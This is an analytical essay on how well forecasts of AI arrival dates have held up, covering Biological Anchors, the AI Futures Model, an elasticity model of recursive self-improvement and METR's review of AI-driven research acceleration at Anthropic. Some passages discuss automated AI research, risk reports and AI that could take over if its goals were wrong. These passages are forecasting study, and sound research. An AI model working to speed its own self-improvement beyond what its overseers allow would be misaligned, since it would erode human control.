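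Good's second forecast, made eight years after his first, put the date 16 years later. None of these men had a measured trend to work from. Some early researchers did have a theory, but they were wrong to believe that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought.

AI's founders were optimistic, but later writers have exaggerated their optimism. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got other basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. In 1960 Simon made his famous prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he also expected people to keep many jobs. John McCarthy, another founder, said in 1977 that AI would take between five and 500 years.

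In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. No such computer existed by 2022, so more than half of them were wrong. The largest group has been right so far. Nobody asked how confident they were, so we can't tell whether the others were overconfident or just gave their best guess.

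Until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that predicted it too early. A 1972 forecast of 200 years might also be badly wrong, but nobody can know that yet. The early failures are therefore weak evidence for the view, often drawn from this history, that AI forecasts are always too early. They give little reason to shift every forecast later, especially as Muehlhauser found that researchers had already become more cautious by the mid-1970s.

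### Biological anchors

The most detailed long-range AI forecast with several years of results behind it is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Biological Anchors. Cotra wanted to date transformative AI, which she took to mean AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and a later retrospective by the same author, Scott Alexander, describe the method, which comes down to four steps:

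1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system of that size.
3. Estimate how fast the computation available for training will grow, as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and better algorithms make each operation go further.
4. Find the date when the available amount reaches the required amount.

Nobody knew how much computation would be required, so Cotra made several estimates, the "anchors" of the title, and took a weighted average. The highest estimate counted all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. The resulting median date was 2053.

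In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened since. Alexander thinks she was right about most of what her critics doubted. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computation, and she came close on how fast spending would rise and chip prices would fall, so she more or less foresaw the building of giant data centres. But he considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, since most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

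Most of the error came from algorithms. The table uses John Crox's 2025 comparison with figures from Epoch AI. The comparison covers both Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it.

| | Expected growth per year | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times (implied by the other rows) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
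| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The two totals differ by a factor of three after one year and, at the same rates, by a factor of about 50,000 after ten years. This growing gap is the drift error from Farmer and Lafond's formula.

Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, closing it takes about 22 years. Correcting only the algorithm figure cuts this to 13 years, and correcting everything cuts it to 12. A tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by less than two years. This arithmetic is cruder than Cotra's model, but it shows why the rate of algorithmic progress, which few people discussed, mattered more than the choice of anchors that critics attacked most.

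Cotra had said that she spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who compared six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim directly at a system that nobody has built. Her estimate of 30% a year corresponds to halving about every 32 months, and Epoch AI's figure to halving in less than eight. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

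At least two readers saw the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed numbers for quantities, such as this rate of improvement, that were uncertain and could change. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median estimate. If following Hobbhahn's advice had widened the range, those dates would have looked much less surprising.

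### Bad luck or a bad method

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was good but one of its numbers was wrong. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. This doesn't show that the corrected model works, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. Alexander is comparing Cotra's date with what people now expect, and they could be wrong too. Only the forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms can be checked against measurements.

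Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach at the time. He argued that brains and evolution are no useful guide to how much computation AI needs, and that some new idea would probably make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. Alexander replies that no new idea has done this, since the reasoning models of 2024 changed the pace too little to count. But he credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates. Yudkowsky reasoned that either existing methods would succeed quickly or people would find new ones, and that AI would arrive before 2050 in both cases.

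*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* sides with Yudkowsky. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent gain came from reasoning models, which Cotra's forecasting model left out. A commenter on the essay thinks this matters less than it seems, because reasoning models' long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep scaling up the method.

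The essay's stronger point is that nothing cancels the error in a guess that has no connection to the truth. When guesses are each wrong by a factor of about two, some of the errors cancel, so the product of five is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, and the essay treats its inclusion as a sign that the process producing the anchors had gone wrong. Alexander replies that dropping all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the date.

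The algorithm figure was a bad estimate of something measurable, so more research could have improved it, but nobody can measure the required amount of computation in advance. Alexander thinks the anchors were about right partly because AI feels roughly as far along as they imply. That impression is reasonable, but it can't support a narrow range of dates. An alternative is to publish the range of possible routes instead of a number. Another commenter did this in 2015, when he had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars and found that sensible assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart.

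### Recent misses in both directions

Since 2020, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the best human forecasters have underestimated it every year. Alexander counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, also found that the median expert on its panel underestimated progress on benchmarks.

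*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised to closer to 75%. If progress continued at those rates, a development the scenario placed three years after its start would take about 4 to 4.6 years. This is a good result for a forecast that many people called absurd, but it covers predictions about a year ahead, and the scenario's most important claims concern what happens after AI begins to speed up AI research.

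The misses on both sides may be weaker evidence than their number suggests. Some experts told Alexander that because AI abilities tend to rise together, years of underestimates might amount to one large mistake rather than many independent ones. If so, they don't guarantee that the next error will also be an underestimate. Others suspect that AI differs from other fields. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, but in AI, people who trusted the single idea that more computation brings more ability have done better so far.

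One recent forecast of an AI date has also largely resolved. On a podcast described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Nate Silver said AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen was much closer. People who extend trend lines also did well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they had long expected AI to reach that level in 2026 or 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) mentions that by early 2026, some of the Institute's work pointed to late 2026.

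That successful forecast was unusually well suited to trend extension because its target was a score researchers were already measuring and the final stretch was short. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices also extended measured trends, and they held up for five years. Her figure for algorithms came from a measured trend too, but on a different task, and it failed. The record therefore favours extending directly measured quantities over a few years, but gives little support to using them to predict when something nobody has measured will happen.

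The long-range forecasts that matter most, including Cotra's 2053, Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 and Erdil's 2045, could still turn out too early, too late or about right. Almost all the long-range forecasts that have resolved date from the 1950s to 1970s, and they had far less evidence behind them than today's. So nobody knows from experience how often a modern 80% interval for an AI date contains the true date.

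### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters may soon be able to hand their work to AI. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems matched superforecasters, the people with the best records in such contests, on a regularly updated set of questions.

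*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, describes tournament wins as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He still thinks AI has a large advantage in research, since it can do in half an hour what would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

The questions in these contests usually resolve within months. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but both periods are shorter than a year. Sempere suspects that habits that help with short-range forecasts may hurt long-range ones. Expecting things to change slowly is usually right over a few months. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, people who call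 it impossible will have better records than people who say 2% until it happens, which takes about 50 years on average.

In November 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that some kinds of question remain untested, including conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. AI did clearly worse on these about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to expect AI to improve at them gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company Cassi has since told him it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, though this is the company's own account.

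Questions about causes are even harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing a way around this using Freeciv, a strategy game like *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, replay it many times and compare the results with the AI's predictions.

AI systems that make forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as people have. Telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. The experts say the system just raises its probability on every AI question without working out what would follow from fast progress.

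Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers. The only good study of 25-year forecasts is Tetlock's, and its forecasters were human. Alexander's ideal experiment would ask an AI that knows nothing of modern events to predict them, but any trace of later history in its training data would spoil the result. For now, no AI has a track record with forecasts as distant as 2040, even if it does well on questions about next month.

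## Forecasts built on causal models of AI progress

Forecasters can look for support in a firm trend, the history of comparable technologies, or a model of what causes the trend. Scott Alexander thinks such a model could be enough on its own. Causal models of AI progress now exist, and the forecasters behind the best-known one changed their predicted dates by years during 2026.

### How the AI Futures Model works

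The AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with a new one, the AI Futures Model. It simulates research at a leading AI company. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company's computing power and research staff grow at rates the forecaster chooses.
2. The staff use some of the computing power for experiments. How much they learn depends on how many experiments they can run and on their research taste, which means their judgement about what to try.
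3. What they learn improves the company's algorithms, so the same amount of training computation produces a more capable AI. Each improvement is harder to find than the one before.
4. Better algorithms and more training computation together raise the AI's ability, which the forecaster converts into a task horizon using METR's data.
5. The more capable AI takes over some of the coding, and later some of the decisions about what to try. This adds to the research effort, so algorithms improve faster.
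6. When the task horizon reaches a level the forecaster has set, the AI counts as an automated coder, able to do all of the company's coding.

The simulation then continues to two later milestones, a superhuman AI researcher that could take over all AI research and a "top-expert-dominating AI" that could automate all white-collar work. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters choose a range for each and run the simulation many times with values from those ranges, which produces a distribution of dates.

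The model still relies on METR's trend to convert ability into a task horizon, and the threshold for an automated coder is still a matter of judgement. It differs from extending a trend line mainly in its fifth step, which makes the pace of future progress depend on how much AI helps with research.

### Whether each gain makes the next one easier

A simpler model shows why that step matters so much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the efficiency of algorithms, *A*, as the inverse of the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability. If an AI company's staff and computing power stay fixed, and the strength of the feedback stays constant, efficiency grows according to

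*dA*/*dt* = *k* · *A*^*E*

Here *k* is a constant and *E* is an elasticity. When efficiency is 1% higher, the yearly improvement is *E*% larger. If *E* is 1, the yearly improvement is proportional to efficiency, so growth is exponential. If *E* is lower, growth slows. If it is higher, growth speeds up without additional staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

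Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. In the next table, the first doubling takes a year in every case.

| | *E* = 0.8 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth doubling | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| First two doublings together | 2.1 years | 2 years | 1.9 years |
| First ten doublings together | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

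The fastest and slowest cases are about three months apart after two doublings and more than 14 years apart after ten. When *E* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. *AI 2027* assumes a superexponential curve of the same shape, but here the shape follows from a quantity that researchers can try to measure.

*E* has two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. Economists find that this effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so companies have had to keep adding researchers to maintain the same growth rate. Past estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1. The second part is the feedback through AI, which equals the effect of better algorithms on AI ability multiplied by the effect of AI ability on research.

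Suppose the direct effect is 0.5. Without any help from AI, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last. If the feedback through AI adds 0.3, *E* is 0.8 and growth still slows, but if it adds 0.7, *E* is 1.2 and growth accelerates. Even an AI that could do all the research might therefore not cause an explosive acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. The statistician I. J. Good assumed otherwise in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

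An acceleration can also be temporary. Some algorithms have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Others depend on steps that AI doesn't improve. If two processes each account for half of the computation and AI reduces the computation for one of them to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI will probably help more with some parts of the work than with others.

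### A trend break that past data can't show

Forecasters have a reason to expect a break in the trend if AI speeds up AI research. AI contributed little to that research until recently, so the trends since 2019 mostly reflect growth in staff, spending and computing power. If AI now does more of the work, progress should be faster than those trends imply, and a forecaster who extends METR's trend will underestimate it.

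The same feedback makes the past trend a less reliable guide to future progress, because data from years when AI was little help contain almost no information about how much it will help later. As recently as 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, an influential study found that AI reduced engineers' productivity.

Past data also can't show which input will hold research back. Leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Because these inputs rose together, it is hard to tell what would happen if AI suddenly supplied far more labor while the number of chips grew as before. Research might speed up a great deal, or a shortage of chips for experiments might soon hold it back. Two of the paper's authors had tried to measure how well labor can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

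Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty with solar modules. A forecaster needs to have seen a cause change before to know how much another change in it will affect the outcome.

A causal model can also predict a slowdown. If *E* is below 1, progress depends on growing inputs, and those may stop growing. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only in larger training runs, so they would be of little use until companies had more chips.

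### "Not currently strong enough"

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple each year, so this is 1.
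- The response of ability to better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The response of research effort to AI ability is the gain in research effort from one more index point. They had almost no direct evidence for it.

The last quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than this.

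To see whether this was plausible, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave no clear benefit at the start. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. They added that it seems to be strengthening.

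The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists several estimates of this rate, and the next table shows how each would change the threshold if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

A fourfold gain in productivity would be enough with the highest estimate, but a twofold gain, about 4% per point, would fall short in every row. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is useful because it shows what to measure, but the present data can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration.

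Even a strong feedback loop might improve only a narrow range of abilities. AI could become very good at the tasks that speed up its own training, such as writing and testing code, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. Forecasting an automated coder may therefore require different evidence from forecasting an AI that can do all white-collar work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

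METR published more direct evidence on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

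The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If those figures are right, Anthropic's pace without help from AI would be only about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

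METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power. In May, METR (2026) had cited evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key domains.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. In September, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times that month. The system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. All three figures lie within METR's interval, so they aren't evidence that the pace rose between September and November.

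METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

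### From faster workers to faster progress

Measures of how much AI helps individual people are much higher than measures of how much it speeds up the company.

| Measure | Multiple | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic, mid-2026 | 8 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, by Anthropic staff's estimate | 4 | Self-reported |
| Productivity with the best internal model, from polls of Anthropic staff in October | 12 | Self-reported, with little effort |
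| Productivity in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 | Self-reported |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress on its test index | 1.9 | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain in *When AI builds itself*. METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.8 times as fast.

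The polls still show how easily Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion could change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff put their gain at about twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Nobody should take that doubling at face value, but if it were accurate, it would clear the 15% threshold as long as the newer model were less than about four and a half index points better. The newer model's score isn't public.

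Even if AI doubles the pace of progress, the acceleration may not sustain itself. Suppose that algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, that the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.5, and that AI doubles the pace with a single boost and contributes nothing further. The pace then falls to 1.4 times its original level after one year and 1.2 times after two, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The pace will stay doubled or rise only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

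METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its present one. Its evidence therefore gives some support to a forecast for 2027 but much less to one for 2035.

### What the sceptics replied

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. The people who saw that evidence disagreed about how to interpret it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too.

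The magazine Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought the report was "missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Critics also questioned whether METR can be an effective check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. METR disclosed that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside.

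The public figures are also less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR warns that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's practical effects.

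These differences change when a milestone would arrive. If it was six years away at the old pace, it would be about five and a half years away at 1.1 times that pace, a little over four at 1.4, just over three at 1.9, and about two at 2.9. Each figure assumes that the new pace holds steady.

OpenAI provided the most important contrary evidence. According to Mother Jones, the company released richer data than METR could publish about Anthropic and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Its researchers still found AI very useful, and many employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day. AI may save a lot of work without speeding up progress much, or the two companies may really differ. We can't tell which from Naam's records of real tasks because, as he notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic hasn't released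 data as detailed as OpenAI's.

A modest increase at OpenAI makes it less likely that the whole field has doubled its pace, but it doesn't refute METR's finding about one company. Together, the two results support a moderate probability of strong feedback.

### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines substantially in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group published another update in August and a much larger one after METR's report. Eli Lifland, quoted by Mowshowitz, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. All of the group's forecasters now thought this milestone would probably come in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

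Kokotajlo and his colleagues said METR's report was their biggest single source of evidence. They wrote that if METR is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They had expected progress to slow down if anything, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of the acceleration that occurred at only about 4%.

The November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, the overall chance of it arriving that year is 45%.

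Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction, but he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were making an update they should have made earlier. The companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, so he asked what people had expected METR to find.

### How much a forecaster should expect to move

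His question reflects a rule of probability. A coherent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move a probability up or down on average, because a forecaster who expected it to rise should raise it now.

Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance and is waiting for a report. There is a 20% chance that the report will be alarming, in which case they would move to 70%. They must then expect to move down to 20% if it isn't, because

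0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

The possible moves differ in size, but their average, weighted by probability, is zero. This holds for any probability and for the mean of a distribution of dates, but only roughly for a median.

The rule allows large revisions only if the forecaster was very uncertain beforehand. The variance of a distribution of dates equals the average variance that will remain after the evidence arrives plus the variance of the revisions. A forecaster whose dates have a standard deviation of one year therefore can't expect typical revisions of three years. If Lifland's 80% interval had been only two years wide, and his distribution bell-shaped, a move of three years would have been almost four standard deviations, which would suggest that the interval had been much too narrow.

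The group's published intervals were far wider than that. Kokotajlo's early 2026 interval for expert-level AI extended past 2050, and he and Lifland both gave 80% intervals of more than a century for artificial superintelligence. The dates they gave in November were well within the range they had considered possible. Readers who remembered only the medians would have thought the group had changed its mind much more than the full distributions showed.

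The modellers can also reply that new evidence should change their forecasts, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that feedback is strong. An acceleration like the one METR measured has a 30% chance of appearing if feedback is strong, but only a 1.1% chance if it is weak, so the forecaster gives it a probability of about 4% overall. After seeing such an acceleration, the forecaster should raise the probability that feedback is strong from 10% to 75%.

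How far to update depends on how easily the measurement could mislead. If an unusual baseline or an unrepresentative set of tests created a 6% chance of seeing the same figure even with weak feedback, the probability of strong feedback rises only to 36%. The redacted evidence could help decide between those two answers, so people who trust METR's reading of it can reasonably update further than people who don't.

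Repeated swings are harder to defend than one large move. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in that probability by the time the question resolves should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, that is 0.16. A single rise to 50% adds 0.09, but a rise to 50%, a fall back to 20% and another rise to 50% add 0.27. Kokotajlo moved his dates later before 2026 and moved them earlier during 2026, though not always for the same milestone. These are too few moves to show that he overreacts to news.

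The forecasts also swing partly because of the models themselves. When *E* is close to 1, a small change in its estimated value can move a distant date by years, so even careful forecasters will keep revising until someone measures the feedback better. The faster pace at Anthropic has been observed for only about a year, so even a forecast for December 2027 covers a slightly longer period than the data behind it.

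## What a confident forecaster would have to show

### Who has to prove what

Many people say that transformative AI within a few decades is too wild an idea to accept without very strong evidence. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he had this reaction himself and tried to work out what could justify it. He thinks it usually means that some simple way of looking at the question makes the claim very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the many that fail. So he looked for similarly simple ways of looking at AI forecasts.

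One of Karnofsky's starting points was a report that uses little information about AI beyond how long people have tried to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded. It gives artificial general intelligence about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These figures aren't tiny because the field is young and investment is growing fast, so a large share of all the effort ever made will fall in the coming decades. Karnofsky also started from economic history. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes him especially sceptical that transformative AI will arrive before 2036. But over the longer run growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends this acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He concludes that transformative AI this century is not an extraordinary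 claim.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how strong the evidence must be. If the starting probability is *p*, the starting odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The next table shows the strength required for Karnofsky's forecast and for two confident ones. For the confident forecasts, the starting probability comes from applying Lindy's rule to about 70 years of failed attempts, and we take "likely" to mean 60%.

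| Claim | Starting probability | Claimed probability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2060 (made in 2021) | 13% | 50% | 7 times likelier if true |
| AI research automated by the end of 2027 (made in November 2026) | 1.5% | 60% | about 100 times likelier if true |
| General AI by 2032 (made in October 2025) | 9% | under 0.1% | at least 100 times likelier if false |

Karnofsky's argument therefore supports a broad forecast like his own much better than a confident one. The two confident forecasts predict opposite outcomes but need about equally strong evidence.

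People can dispute the starting probabilities because there is no agreed default, as noted in the reply to Landau-Taylor. If each recent year counts as four, as Carl Shulman suggests, the fast claim needs evidence of strength 25 and the slow one needs evidence of strength 400. But any starting point that makes one claim easier to defend makes the other harder. With no default, neither side can leave the burden of proof to the other, and anyone with a narrow range still has to explain why the years just outside it are so much less likely.

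Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are hardly ever closer to the truth, though they should be about half the time. Suppose two equally credible forecasters are each 90% sure, one of 2027–2030 and the other of 2040–2050. A reader who can't tell which is right should give each range about 45%.

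Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He is forecasting when we will have AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He adds that many experts also have broad ranges. Every estimate in a 2023 collection by Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

Disagreement matters less if one side has evidence that the other lacks, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic. But METR says its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine that evidence, so better access has not yet produced agreement.

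Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a stronger objection. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. The first two are close to the supports that the general argument requires. Judgement, they say, only spares the forecaster from explaining the number. A track record could make up for the missing explanation, but not when the events are very rare. They imagine two forecasters who are both perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Showing reliably which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

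Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about human extinction, and only part of their argument applies to forecasts of when general AI will arrive. Forecasters can be scored on nearer AI milestones, and the two accept that skill at predicting those would be some evidence of skill at predicting later ones. They object that the milestones are poorly defined. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exam results, which they think tell policymakers little. Their point about rare events applies fully to anyone who gives general AI a chance below 0.1%.

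They also put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI because of high risk estimates, since a government should be able to justify limits on freedom. That is a rule about policy and doesn't make late dates more likely. A reader of the essay replied that if the estimates are so unreliable, its authors can't be confident that restrictions would do harm either. Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy.

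### Eight requirements

A confident forecaster should be able to provide the following:

1. A precisely stated target event. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things that people mean by "timelines", from AI with a particular ability to the point where human decisions no longer change the outcome. The test is whether two people who disagree about AI would agree that the event had happened.
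2. A series that is long relative to the lead time. A short record leaves the slope uncertain, and the resulting error grows with the lead time. The test is to divide the lead time by the time since the trend last changed. The result should be well below 1.
3. Success in hindcasts. A method can fit old data well and still predict badly. The test is to run it on the data available at several past dates and count how often its 80% intervals contained what followed.
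4. Survival against rival curves. Curves that agree over the measured years can differ enormously later. The test is to use every curve that fits about as well, including one that levels off, and see whether the date stays within the stated range.
5. A defended link from the measure to the event. A trend gives a date only if someone knows which level corresponds to the event. The test is to predict AI's success at real work from its test results before anyone measures it.
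6. An explanation of why the trend will continue, or why it will stop. A trend lasts only as long as its causes do. The test is whether the same explanation would have predicted an earlier change in the trend.
7. A list of plausible surprises and their effect on the date. Lasting surprises widen long-range forecasts more than anything else. The test is to give each one a probability and a delay or speedup, and check that the range allows for them.
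8. Near-term markers that would change the forecaster's mind. Without them, nobody learns anything until the date has passed. The test is whether the forecaster publishes them in advance and says how far each would move the forecast.

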